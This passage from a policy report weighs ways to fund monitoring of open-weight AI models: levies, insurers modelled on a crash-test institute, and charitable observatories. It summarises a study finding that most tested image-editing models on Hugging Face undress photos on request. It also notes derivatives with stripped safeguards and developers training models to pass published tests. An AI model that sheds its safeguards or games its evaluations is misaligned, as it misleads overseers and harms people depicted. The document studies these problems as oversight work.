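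Revenue is much harder to fake, since companies already report it to tax authorities and investors. In late 2026 OpenAI's revenue was reportedly running at about $50 billion a year. A levy of 0.02 per cent would come to

$50 billion × 0.0002 = $10 million,

or two cents for every hundred dollars of sales. OpenAI alone would pay for almost 90 per cent of the monitoring, and the sum equals what Congress gave the US centre for the whole of 2026. The law would need to say whether sales through partners count in full, and how to separate a company's AI revenue from the rest. For Google or Nvidia, that second calculation could be difficult.

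The last option is to charge for the computing power used in training. At the chip price and speed assumed earlier, training Sorrel would cost about $25 million, so a 1 per cent charge would be $250,000. The hospital firm would owe a tiny fraction of a cent for its fine-tuning, and the law could exempt it. Developers with large budgets would pay whether or not they had any sales. However, outsiders can't easily check how much computing power a developer used, and a cheaply trained model can still be dangerous.

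Revenue looks like the best main basis for a levy. It raises enough money at a rate too low to change anyone's plans, and tax authorities already know how to collect it.

### Would a levy discourage open models?

A levy could discourage open releases if it applied only to companies that release weights. The developers of the strongest American models hold back even their older ones, partly because they fear that rivals will train new models on them, according to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. A charge for each release would give them another reason to keep those models closed. Industry would surely resist such a levy. OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta have already signed a letter against "premature restrictions" on open models, as TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reported.

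A fee of $59,000 per release would be less than a quarter of one per cent of the $25 million it cost to train Sorrel, and no company would abandon a project of that size over it. But the same fee could easily stop a small laboratory from publishing a model it had trained for $20,000. Exempting small developers would fix most of this problem. A levy on revenue would avoid it entirely, because a company would owe the same amount whether or not it published its weights.

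Closed developers could complain that a revenue levy would make them pay to monitor other companies' models. OpenAI would pay mostly for the supervision of models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Google, some of which compete with its own, and could fairly call the levy a tax. By contrast, Meta pays for its own supervision under the Digital Services Act.

There are good reasons to ask closed developers for a share of the cost of monitoring open models, though hardly for nearly all of it. Several large ones, including OpenAI, also release open models. Closed developers also benefit from the warnings that monitoring produces, since criminals can use an open model stripped of its safeguards against them as easily as against a hospital.

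A government could instead split the cost between the charge on computing power and a levy on revenue. In the monitoring budget, evaluating base models and derivatives and making modified versions cost about $4.8 million. Developers that release weights could pay for this through the first charge, which at 1 per cent would need to cover about 19 models like Sorrel. The other $6.4 million pays for tracing, screening, new tests and warnings, which help everybody. A levy of 0.02 per cent on $32 billion of revenue would raise that amount. In practice the levy would cover far more revenue, so the rate could be lower.

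### Reaching developers in China

Chinese models account for about two-fifths of downloads on Hugging Face, so an American or European levy that didn't cover Chinese developers would leave other developers paying to monitor Chinese models, which would be much of the work.

A government can't tax a Chinese developer that has no business in its country, but Europe could charge any that sells access to its models there. The European Commission already charges TikTok, which belongs to the Chinese company ByteDance, a supervisory fee because it has a large business in Europe.

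A government could also charge the companies that run Chinese models for paying customers. The Manhattan Institute points out that Amazon, Microsoft and specialists like Together AI and Fireworks can offer these models because the weights are public. A levy on what customers pay such hosts would apply equally to Chinese and American models, much as a sales tax does. At 0.02 per cent, it would be too small for customers to notice. The levy would miss anyone who runs a model on their own machines, including many of the people a monitor worries about most. This gap is tolerable because the levy's only purpose is to raise money, and the monitor can still test the models of developers who pay nothing.

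Politics is a bigger obstacle than geography, at least in the United States, because a levy needs a law. Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal AI legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. So far Trump has asked companies for promises instead, which don't provide any money for a monitor.

### Legal protection in return for testing

A government could instead offer developers something they want in return for commitments. American AI companies have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against security threats such as the theft and copying of their models. The Manhattan Institute proposes that companies claiming this protection be required to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models have passed independent risk evaluations.

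This bargain is attractive because it requires no new tax, is voluntary for companies, and leads to more open models rather than fewer. It would also give developers a reason to accept tests that the government's review doesn't require of open models.

Funding monitoring through developers' commitments to evaluate models before release leaves a large gap, because those evaluations can't find the derivatives that people make afterwards. A fixed schedule could also create pressure to pass a model that was due out the next week, particularly if the developer chose and paid the evaluator. Chinese developers gain little from protection under American antitrust law.

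Congress could fix the first two problems by requiring any company that wants the protection to pay a fixed annual sum into a central fund for as long as it keeps the protection. The fund would choose the evaluators, have a second group repeat a fifth of their tests, and continue to monitor each model's derivatives after release. If all six companies that signed the White House accord joined, each would owe about $2 million a year.

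## Insurers

An insurer pays when its clients have accidents, so it has a financial reason to prevent them even without a levy or a promise to the White House. If insurers had to pay for enough of the harm that open models cause, some might monitor the models.

An insurer agrees to cover certain losses in return for a regular fee, called the premium. It first examines the client to decide whether to offer cover, at what price and on what conditions, which is called underwriting. Most policies also contain exclusions, which are losses the insurer will not pay for.

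Suppose the hospital software firm wants insurance against mistakes by its version of Sorrel, and the insurer estimates a 2 per cent chance each year of a $5 million claim (these numbers are invented). Claims would cost the insurer $100,000 a year on average, so it has to charge more than that. If it spends $2,000 on an evaluation and finds a fault that accounts for half the risk, it can insist that the firm fix it, which would save the insurer about $50,000 a year. Checking a second client that runs the same model would cost almost nothing.

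Insurance can also make people careless because the insurer will pay for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts at prevention outweigh moral hazard.

### The crash-test institute

The best precedent is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which crash-tests cars in the United States and publishes the results. Three associations representing 80 per cent of the American car insurance market founded it in 1959, according to IIHS's *Who we are*. IIHS's *Membership* lists more than 100 supporting insurers, which together collect 94 per cent of the country's private car liability premiums. Insurers and their associations provide all of its funding, according to IIHS's *Member groups*, so carmakers cannot withdraw funding over a poor rating.

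A sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, publishes insurance losses by make and model. Insurers can therefore see which cars cost them most, and the crash tests help explain why.

In 2012 IIHS introduced a test in which only the front corner of a car hits a barrier, at 64 kilometres an hour. Crashes of this kind make up nearly a quarter of American frontal crashes that cause serious injury or death, according to Claims Journal's *Half of Small Cars Score Badly on Tougher U.S. Crash Tests* (2013). Engineers rate the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor based on how well its structure held up, what injuries the dummy's sensors recorded and how the dummy moved (IIHS, *About our tests*).

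Carmakers responded quickly. By late 2014, thirteen had redesigned models to do better in the test, according to *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance* (Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues, 2014). Some reinforced the passenger compartment, while others added parts that absorbed energy or pushed the car sideways, away from the barrier. The Autopian's *A New Crash Test Is Kicking Automakers' Butts* adds that the changes sometimes required a lot of money and space. This is good evidence that the ratings changed how companies design cars, though it doesn't show how many lives the changes saved.

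Some carmakers fitted their designs too closely to the IIHS crash test. IIHS had tested only the driver's side, and when it tested the passenger side of several cars, the passenger fared worse. Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher* describes a Toyota RAV4 with an extra structural connection on one side only. IIHS began publishing passenger-side ratings in 2017, and most cars now do well on both sides. A developer could similarly train a model to refuse the exact questions in a published test.

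IIHS also keeps testing a product after its maker has tried to fix it. The Jeep Wrangler tipped over in a test of the 2019 model and again in 2022, despite some modifications. Only Wranglers built after October 2025 earn an acceptable rating, according to IIHS's *Jeep Wrangler modifications solve crash-test tipping issue*. IIHS published the bad result and repeated the test without any power to order the change, and any monitor of open models could do the same.

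### How open models differ from cars

The institute has advantages that a monitor of open AI models would mostly lack. Car models such as the Wrangler and the RAV4 are easy to tell apart, and insurers pool their claims data. Most serious crashes also cost some insurer money, because every state except New Hampshire requires liability insurance for cars, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS.

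A model's name is a much less reliable identifier than a car's. A company may not know which model is inside a product it has bought, and insurers know even less. In a 2025 survey of the Lloyd's insurance market in London, respondents reported that "little data on AI usage is currently collected during underwriting". CSIS states that insurers cannot see which models their clients run.

Underwriters at Beazley have begun to ask how clients govern their use of AI, and Munich Re evaluated a mortgage-screening tool before insuring its performance. An insurer that examines a system this closely probably learns which model the system uses. But CSIS names no insurer that asks clients which open model or derivative they run, and it is unclear whether any insurer routinely does.

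An insurer could easily start by asking for the hash of the client's model file and looking it up in a list of tested models. A client that had altered the model itself could run a tracing tool and report the parent model. Open weights help the insurer because it can test the same file that the client uses. With the most restricted closed models, by contrast, insurers have to "price uncertainty rather than risk", according to the broker Gallagher Re, quoted by CSIS.

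Pooling claims would be harder. CSIS's examples of losses from AI inventing or faking things range from 812 Canadian dollars, for bad advice from Air Canada's chatbot, to $25 million, for a deepfake fraud against the engineering firm Arup. That range gives an underwriter little idea of what the next claim will cost. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) points out that after a cyberattack, the victim and its insurer may never learn that the attacker used AI. CSIS wants the government to create a national database of AI incidents. For the database to be useful for open models, each report would need to name the model and, if possible, its parent model.

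Many losses would never reach an insurer. If the hospital firm's version of Sorrel recommends the wrong dose to a doctor, the patient can sue the firm and the firm can claim on its policy. The person who stripped Sorrel's safeguards and the criminal who uses the result have no policy. If a woman whose face appears in a pornographic image can't find out who made it, she has nobody to sue, and no insurer receives a claim. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) argues that insurance probably won't make companies pay for the harm they cause unless the law makes them liable for it.

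Cyber insurers are a partial exception, because they pay when criminals attack their clients, whichever model the criminals used. William Altman of CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, notes that ransomware used to need a team, whose cost limited how many victims were worth attacking. If an open model can do the team's work, small companies become worthwhile targets. A cyber insurer therefore has good reason to want early warning of a model like Kimi K3. But AISI already publishes such warnings for free, so the insurer may see little need to pay for its own.

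### What AI insurance covers now

American insurers have spent much of 2026 working to exclude AI errors from their coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced three exclusions for generative AI in January. Insurers had asked for them, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

The broadest of ISO's generative AI exclusions removes cover for injuries, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. A second removes cover for personal and advertising injury alone, and a third applies to a company's products and finished work. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by April, five large insurers, including Chubb, Travelers and AIG, had filed to adopt these forms or their own versions. AIG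 said it had no current plans to use its exclusion.

A review of state filings found 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions in force across 49 states by the middle of the year. It is hard to tell from these records how many businesses have lost cover. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) adds that no product from a state-licensed ("admitted") insurer replaces what the exclusions remove. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risks to underwriters, says that many companies have lost AI cover without buying a replacement policy. She has a commercial interest in this claim, but the filings are consistent with it.

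Exclusions make sense for an insurer that can't estimate a risk. But they also remove its reason to monitor Sorrel, because Sorrel's mistakes cost it nothing if the policy excludes them. Insurers also get no claims data on the risks they exclude, so those risks stay hard to price.

A few specialists do sell cover. Munich Re agrees a target with the client, such as a maximum error rate, and pays if the system fails to meet it. Armilla, a start-up that also assesses AI models, offers up to $25 million of cover through underwriters at Lloyd's. Its policy covers legal costs and damages when an AI product makes serious errors or fails to perform as intended, according to Coverager's *Armilla launches AI Liability Insurance*. AXA XL covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models but not those that use someone else's service. The hospital firm, which fine-tunes and runs its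 own version of Sorrel, might therefore find cover more easily than a rival that pays to use another company's chatbot.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million in coverage and combines insurance with a safety standard and independent testing. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that "independent bodies", not Toyota, do the crash testing for cars. The comparison is only partly right, because Toyota isn't a client of IIHS, while AIUC's policyholders include ElevenLabs, which develops AI models itself. But an insurer that passes a dangerous product may have to pay for the damage, which the auditors in Gujarat didn't have to do when they invented a reading.

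Insurers also have a reason to trace the origins of their clients' models, because one fault can produce many claims at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $1 million to an AI failure. It pays $10 million a year on average. If the failures are unrelated, it will pay more than $20 million less than once in 500 years. But if every client runs a derivative of Sorrel and the failures would come from a fault they all inherited, the insurer still pays $10 million a year on average but has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing $1 billion, which could bankrupt it.

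techUK (2026), summarising a panel discussion, warns that insurers may already be covering many companies that depend on the same AI system without knowing it. Tracing would tell them, and it costs far less than full evaluation. This may be the part of monitoring that insurers would buy first, although they would want to trace their own clients' models rather than the whole hub.

### The record of cyber insurance

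People had similar hopes for cyber insurance, which has existed since the 1990s. Insurers would reward companies for good security and refuse to cover those that neglected it, so hackers would find fewer easy victims.

*Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), written for an association of insurance companies, collects the evidence. In one survey, 76 per cent of companies had spent more on security in order to apply for cover. In another, 96 per cent had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. Companies that sell security products ran both surveys, and buying a product does not necessarily keep hackers out. Some individual cases are more convincing. Allianz refused to insure an airport that, among other weaknesses, let staff log in remotely without a second proof of identity. In March 2024, insurers warned clients about a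 flaw in Citrix software and told them how to fix it.

The same review describes a less flattering study of American data from a large insurance broker. Insurers still chose clients largely from questionnaires the clients filled in themselves, though outside scans of their systems may predict claims better. The insurers limited losses mainly by capping payouts rather than charging careless companies more.

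Schwarcz and Wolff are even more sceptical. They argue that insurers mostly set premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so improving security may not lower a company's premium. Clients and brokers also resist intrusive checks, and an insurer that insists on them can lose business to a rival. After an attack, the lawyers insurers provide sometimes discourage investigators from recording which safeguards were in place, because a victim might use the record in court.

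This last habit would be very damaging in a monitor. If an insurer found that the hospital firm's model gave dangerous advice, publishing the result could help patients sue the insurer's own client. The insurer might instead make the firm replace the model without telling the model's other users. IIHS avoids most of this conflict because it rates the car rather than the driver. An insurers' institute for AI should likewise rate Sorrel and its public derivatives, and leave clients' private versions to those clients' insurers.

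Insurers have had some success. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits them with helping to make a second proof of identity a standard requirement for logging in. Insurers can check this simple measure, and clients can adopt it in weeks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that AI insurers could similarly refuse cover unless a client adopts particular protections, even if they can't measure the client's risk precisely. For open models, they could require clients to use only models that have passed a screening test. But most insurers have no experts who could design the test, so they would have to hire some or pay somebody else to design it.

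### Why one insurer won't pay

Even an insurer with a clear interest in monitoring may leave it to others. Suppose, using invented figures, that monitoring open models costs $5 million a year and prevents $20 million in insured losses, spread across insurers by market share.

| Who pays | Market share | Losses avoided | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One insurer | 10% | $2 million | $5 million | Loses $3 million |
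| An association | 60% | $12 million | $5 million | Gains $7 million |

The single insurer declines, although monitoring would save the industry four times its cost. In general, if monitoring costs *C* and prevents insured losses of *B*, it pays for a group with market share *s* only when

*s* × *B* > *C*, or *s* > *C*/*B*.

Here the group of insurers needs more than a quarter of the market. If a full year's monitoring costs $11.2 million, as estimated earlier, an association with 60 per cent of the market would have to prevent about $18.7 million in insured losses across the market to break even. Preventing one fraud the size of Arup's would be enough if insurers had covered all of it, but nobody yet knows how often monitoring would stop such frauds.

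Competition can reduce what an insurer gains from making its clients safer, because a rival can then offer them a lower premium without having paid for the work.

An association can also lose members. In the example, a member with 10 per cent of the market would pay a sixth of the cost, or about $830,000. If it left, the others would still have half the market and good reason to continue, so it would keep its $2 million benefit and save the fee. If too many members left for this reason, the association would collapse. In its strategic plan for 2025 to 2029, IIHS calls keeping its current members the "primary focus" of its work with the industry.

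### Making insurance compulsory

A government could strengthen the incentive by requiring AI companies to carry insurance. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has called for this, citing nuclear power as a precedent. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases its premiums partly on what its inspectors find.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for AIUC, argues that only the few developers of the most advanced models should have to carry insurance, with at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. They could not satisfy the law with a captive, an insurer that they own and that covers only them. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to write such large policies, so developers would have to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, or the government would have to make insurers share the risk.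 Either way, a single insurer would bear nearly all the losses, so it couldn't leave prevention to others.

That would solve the free-rider problem, but premiums for open models could be very high. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* estimates that insurers would charge 6 to 10 per cent of the sum covered, even for policies of a few hundred million dollars. A $300 million policy would then cost $18 million to $30 million a year, about as much as it cost to train Sorrel. Five such policies would bring in $90 million to $150 million, so monitoring would take roughly a tenth of the premiums. But at that price, a company that gives its weights away might well keep its next model closed.

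Claims could also arrive many years late, because people may still be using copies of Sorrel after its developer has stopped paying premiums or gone out of business. Insurers handle such delayed claims badly, as they found with asbestos. A court would have to decide whether the developer was responsible for what a stranger did with a stripped copy. If the developer wasn't responsible, its insurer would owe nothing and have little reason to look for stripped copies.

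CSIS objects to the nuclear comparison because the United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places, while companies have built AI models into millions of business processes. Modified versions of open models add to this problem, because a narrow insurance requirement would cover Sorrel's developer but none of the people who alter Sorrel.

The government could instead require insurance from businesses that use AI in risky work, such as the hospital firm. This would produce claims data and give insurers a reason to ask which model each client runs. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts that such a broad requirement would achieve little, because insurers make less effort for many small clients than for a few large ones. Car insurance suggests that an association can partly make up for this, since drivers are small clients too. But the industry didn't found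 IIHS until 1959, 32 years after Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory.

A law could save those years by requiring every insurer that sells the compulsory cover to help pay for a joint testing institute. An insurer could then leave the institute only if it stopped selling the cover. If 50,000 businesses had to buy the cover, full monitoring would add about $224 a year to each premium.

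## Charitably funded observatories

An observatory here is a group that collects data on something it doesn't control and publishes the results. Charities and universities already monitor parts of the open-model world without waiting for a law or for insurers to organise, but none follows open models and their derivatives as a whole. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, has come closest to showing what an ordinary visitor to Hugging Face can do with the models there.

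According to AI Forensics' *About us* page, Claudio Agosti and Marc Faddoul founded the group in 2021. It grew out of Tracking Exposed, a project Agosti started in 2016 with help from Italian hacktivists to hold online platforms to account.

### The investigation of Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI Forensics published *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a study of Spaces, the small apps on Hugging Face that let visitors run a model in their browser. The study first examined the apps' filters. On 25 June AI Forensics collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 kinds of generative task, and had the language model GLM-5.2 read the code of those that produced images or video. Of nearly 500 apps, 3 per cent (about 15) checked their output, mostly with a standard filter that comes with the image generator Stable Diffusion. None checked the visitor's request or picture.

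Reading the code would not reveal a filter built into a model, so AI Forensics also tested the models. It chose the nine behind the image-editing apps that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant. It gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and asked once, in plain words, for a version without clothes. Seven produced one. Nine is a small sample, but these were the models a visitor would come across first.

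AI Forensics put up its own image-editing apps to find out what visitors wanted. It gave the apps no sexual branding and told visitors not to submit personal information or pictures they had no rights to. The apps made no images and answered every request with an error message. In a week they received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. The researchers used an open model from Google to sort the requests and checked a sample of the results.

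Of these requests, 73 per cent were sexual, or about 790. Most of the sexual ones (83 per cent) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, who was nearly always a woman. Some 6.7 per cent of the sexual requests targeted a child, which is about 4.9 per cent of all requests. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, later gave a slightly lower figure of up to 4.5 per cent. (NCII stands for non-consensual intimate imagery.)

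AI Forensics considers 73 per cent a lower bound, because apps that advertise sexual images presumably attract more of these requests. But the error message may have pushed the figure up, since someone who gets an error may reword the request and try again, and each attempt counts as a new request. A visitor who only wanted to remove a background might give up sooner. The researchers deliberately recorded no accounts or internet addresses, so they can't say how many people made requests, or how many of the people pictured were real. Even if half of the sexual requests were repeats, removing them would leave 57 per cent of the remaining requests sexual.

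Only 3.6 per cent of requests involved a recognisable person, whereas most of the adapters that users copied from Civitai imitated celebrities. This is probably because training an adapter takes a collection of photographs of one person, which is easy to find for an actress, while an image editor needs only one picture, so it can also be used on a neighbour.

People also trade celebrity adapters on sites that AI Forensics didn't examine. *It Takes a Forum* (Butler, 2026) analysed 165 days of discussion in 2025 and found 156 adapters targeting 141 famous women on 4chan, and links to 54 commercial undressing apps on Reddit. A monitor that watched only model hubs would miss much of this activity.

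### An automatic detector

According to press reports that Hassan cites, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools, and said that filtering requests or scanning outputs across the whole platform was technically impossible. The claim of impossibility has some merit, because each Space runs code that its uploader wrote.

In response, AI Forensics announced a prototype detector that gets around the problem by testing the apps instead of filtering what visitors do with them. The announcement came on 5 August in an update to the web page for its study *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), eight days after the study came out. The detector visits an app as a user would, submits a picture with a request, and examines the result.

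Nudity alone is not enough for an alarm, since people can make sexual images of invented or consenting adults. The output must also show the same person as the input. Face-recognition software such as ArcFace turns a face into a list of numbers. If *a* is the list for the face in the original picture and *b* the list for the face in the result, the detector flags an app when

similarity(*a*, *b*) > *t*, and the result is sexual.

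Separate software judges whether the result is sexual. If the threshold *t* is set too low, the detector will wrongly flag apps that swap in a stranger's face, and if it is set too high, it will miss apps that alter the face slightly.

Bouchaud and Faddoul admit other weaknesses in the detector. Its nudity test won't catch degrading pictures of clothed women, which some visitors wanted. If somebody names a celebrity without supplying a picture, the detector has no original face to compare. It also works only on apps that other software can operate. Of the 55 image-editing apps then trending on Hugging Face, 83 per cent used Gradio, a toolkit that usually makes this possible.

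The detector found "multiple" apps that could undress people, but AI Forensics published neither the number nor the error rate. Hugging Face would need both before letting such a tool remove apps automatically. An uploader could also program an app to recognise and refuse the test picture, so the testers would have to keep changing pictures. Still, the detector seems good enough to use now to pick out apps for moderators to check, which weakens the argument that Hugging Face can do nothing until somebody complains.

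Regulators responded quickly to the July study, though none ordered anything. *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported two days after the study's publication that the European Commission was examining the findings. The French high commissioner's referral and Hassan's letter came in the same week. Hassan asked how many apps Hugging Face had identified as able to make such images and how many it had removed. A regularly used detector would help answer those questions.

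The detector may be more useful now that the EU's ban on undressing apps is in force. Bouchaud and Semenzin describe the ban as covering both apps designed to make these images and apps without reasonable safeguards against making them. A regulator would struggle to prove what an app's maker intended, but can easily show that the app undressed a test picture.

### Measuring the gap and mapping the families

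Epoch AI, the non-profit that estimated in October that open models were six to seven months behind on hacking, had measured the gap before. In *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024), it estimated a gap of 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. A year later, it found an average gap of about three months on an index that combines many benchmarks.

The figures come from different tests of different skills, so they don't establish a trend, even though in that order they seem to show the gap closing and then doubling. Officials who want to know how much warning they have would learn more from the same measurement repeated every three months. Like the governments' estimates, Epoch's gap estimates describe models as their developers released them.

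Academics have done more work on derivative models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* uses weekly download data from June 2020 to August 2025. It shows the big American companies losing download share to Chinese developers and to independent uploaders, many of whom specialise in compressing and adapting other people's models. These specialists would be a good place for a monitor to start looking for altered copies of Sorrel.

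*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) examined how far Civitai and Hugging Face were hosting deepfake generators, because researchers had studied the images much more than the models that made them. The French data-protection authority is similarly interested in where models come from, because personal data used to train one model can pass to models derived from it. *Open source AI project* (Berkouk and Charles, 2025) describes the authority's project to trace the family trees of models and datasets on Hugging Face. It lists an AI specialist and an intern as its authors, so a first map evidently doesn't need a large team.

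Updating a dataset is less attractive work than creating one, because universities reward new findings and an update rarely counts as one. The *Economies of Open Intelligence* dataset ends before the release of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, so it contains none of their derivatives.

| Observatory | Who pays | How often it reports | What this work leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | Mostly foundations | A study in July 2026 and a follow-up in August | Language models, private and gated apps, other hubs |
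| Epoch AI's *Our funding* (gap estimates) | Mostly one large foundation, plus paid work for industry | At irregular intervals | Derivatives and the state of their safeguards |
| *Economies of Open Intelligence* | The researchers' employers, including Hugging Face | Weekly figures up to August 2025 | What the models can do |

### Small teams and one very large donor

The AI Forensics study credits one researcher, who wrote it up with one colleague. Their idea was good, and it got the attention of the Commission, a French commissioner and an American senator. But full monitoring of open models would need 38 people every year, and most of their work would never be reported in the news. In November, a journalist, Stokel-Walker, found an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1 on the hub.

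European charitable money for this sort of work is scarce. The European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* reports that the fund distributed €2.4 million of new funding in 2025 and received a record 325 proposals. The full monitoring budget of $11.2 million is roughly four times the new funding it distributed that year. Metadata and tracing would cost $800,000 a year, nearly a third of that funding.

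Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the few foundations that could pay for the whole system. It gives away hundreds of millions of dollars a year and has been Epoch's main funder. Its money comes mostly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, whose closed models compete with open ones.

Chinese developers might doubt a monitor with that backing, although there is no sign that the connection has affected Epoch's figures, and its October estimate is close to the British government's. But a monitor would make many judgements that nobody else checks, so it should have several funders and publish its results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

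AI Forensics looks better on this test. Its funders have included the Open Society Foundations, whose money comes from a fortune made in finance, and Luminate, whose money comes from one made at eBay. Neither funder sells AI models, although critics may object to their politics.

Developer funding has already embarrassed Epoch AI. In 2024 it built FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, with funding from OpenAI, which also got access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know this until OpenAI announced a model that did well on FrontierMath. Epoch AI later accepted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians. It promises to disclose any research sponsorship or data-access agreement with industry, and it charges companies at least what a consultant would, so that it doesn't subsidise them.

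Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, within a diversified portfolio, and puts the gains towards its work. This is a minor conflict of interest for a group that studies trends, but it would be serious for a monitor whose warnings could move a share price. For example, a monitor about to announce a dangerous fault in a Qwen model should not own shares in Alibaba, let alone be able to sell them before the announcement.

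FAR.AI, which tests models for the European Commission and does paid work for developers, has rules that a monitor could copy. In *We are committed to transparency*, it reserves the right to publish insights that aren't confidential and says it has turned down contracts that restricted this right. It may delay publication to prevent harm, for example until a flaw is fixed, but not to protect a company from its competitors. It also promises to disclose what share of its revenue comes from consulting for developers.

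A less obvious limit on academic independence is that outside researchers need Hugging Face's help to get a model's weekly download history, which the hub's public pages don't show. *Economies of Open Intelligence* had several co-authors who worked at the company, and its acknowledgements thank a member of the company's staff for help in collecting the download data. The study looks sound, but the company might be less helpful to a team that wanted the same data to show how many people download stripped models.

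### Working without legal powers

None of these groups can demand a document or have a model removed. They work with what is public and what companies choose to share. AI Forensics needed only public apps and an ordinary account, but Hugging Face could close such accounts or forbid automated testing in its terms. Researchers' right to access data under EU law wouldn't help, because it applies only to the largest platforms.

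Breaking a platform's terms can also lead to a lawsuit. In 2023 Elon Musk's company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a charity that had criticised it, over how the charity collected its data. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024 and concluded that X wanted to punish the charity for what it had said. The charity still had to pay for lawyers, and a group with a dozen staff could run out of money even while winning in court. Perhaps with this in mind, AI Forensics states that it makes no legal accusation in its study against Hugging Face or anyone who built a Space.

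The law is strictest on sexual images of children. In the United States, making or possessing them is a crime, and researchers have no general exemption. An observatory that tested whether a model would produce such an image could therefore break the law itself. To minimise harm, AI Forensics made sure the apps it put up produced no images, so it could show that people asked for sexual images of children but not how many other apps would have supplied them.

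Observatories can search for abuse material indirectly. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group, searched LAION-5B, a huge public list of images that developers had used to train image generators. Its researchers compared hashes of the images with those of known abuse material and sent possible matches to organisations that could legally check them. They found 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside organisations confirmed about 1,000. The list's publishers took it offline.

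*Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes checking a model's weights and inner workings for traces of its training images, without generating any pictures. The proposal combines several techniques but leaves controlled experiments to future work, so it is too early to rely on it.

A legal exemption would be simpler. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that gets child sexual abuse images taken down, can view them under an agreement between police and prosecutors. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised testers check whether AI models can produce such images. An observatory with that permission could test the models directly, which most charities can't do now.

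### Two observatories that lost their money

The Stanford Internet Observatory did not last long after the LAION study. It had opened in 2019 with $5 million from the philanthropist Craig Newmark to study how people abuse the internet. During the 2020 American election, it and its partners reported false claims about voting to social media companies. Republicans in Congress called this censorship and subpoenaed the observatory's records, and activists sued.

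By June 2024 the observatory was down to three staff, according to the newsletter Platformer, which also reported that the legal fight had cost Stanford millions of dollars. The observatory's founding director had left, and the university had not renewed the research manager's contract. Stanford denied that it was closing the observatory because of outside pressure. It said the founding grants would soon run out and the work on child safety would continue.

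Both explanations may be true. When the grants ended, the observatory was expensive to defend and a new donor could expect a subpoena too.

The Shadowserver Foundation came closer to sudden collapse but survived. It scans the public internet every day for infected and badly protected computers, then sends free reports to the people responsible for them and to national cybersecurity teams in more than a hundred countries. It can't force anyone to fix the problems it finds. For years its main sponsor was the network equipment maker Cisco, which also housed its servers.

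Cisco withdrew in early 2020, and Shadowserver had until late May to move out. *Wired* reported in March that Shadowserver needed $400,000 within weeks and another $1.7 million to get through the year. Shadowserver raised enough to continue. Trend Micro, a security company, promised $600,000 over three years, and other companies, charities and individuals helped. Shadowserver later set up a membership scheme to depend less on any one sponsor.

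Both observatories relied too heavily on one backer, and neither had enough in reserve for an emergency. Their outcomes differed because of replacement funding. Shadowserver's came from several sources, including multi-year pledges, because thousands of organisations used its reports every day and would have noticed at once if the reports stopped. Stanford's studies helped the public in general, so nobody in particular felt obliged to pay for the next one.

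Politics also mattered, perhaps more than the funding terms. No powerful group wanted Shadowserver closed. A monitor of open models could stay fairly uncontroversial if it mostly sent warnings to companies such as the hospital firm. That would be harder once it published a bad result for an American developer with allies in the White House, or if people came to see it as a weapon against Chinese developers.

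### Endowments, contracts and fees

An endowment gives a monitor the most freedom, because nobody can stop paying. If the monitor costs *C* a year and can safely spend a share *r* of its investments, it needs an endowment of

*E* = *C* / *r*.

At an annual payout of 4 per cent, an endowment would need $280 million to fund the full system, or $20 million to fund metadata and tracing alone. Several foundations could afford the smaller sum. The larger one is a lot to commit before anyone knows whether the monitor is any good, and nobody could cut off its money if it turned out to be slow or careless. The endowment's investments would also need some thought, since even an ordinary American share fund holds a large stake in Nvidia.

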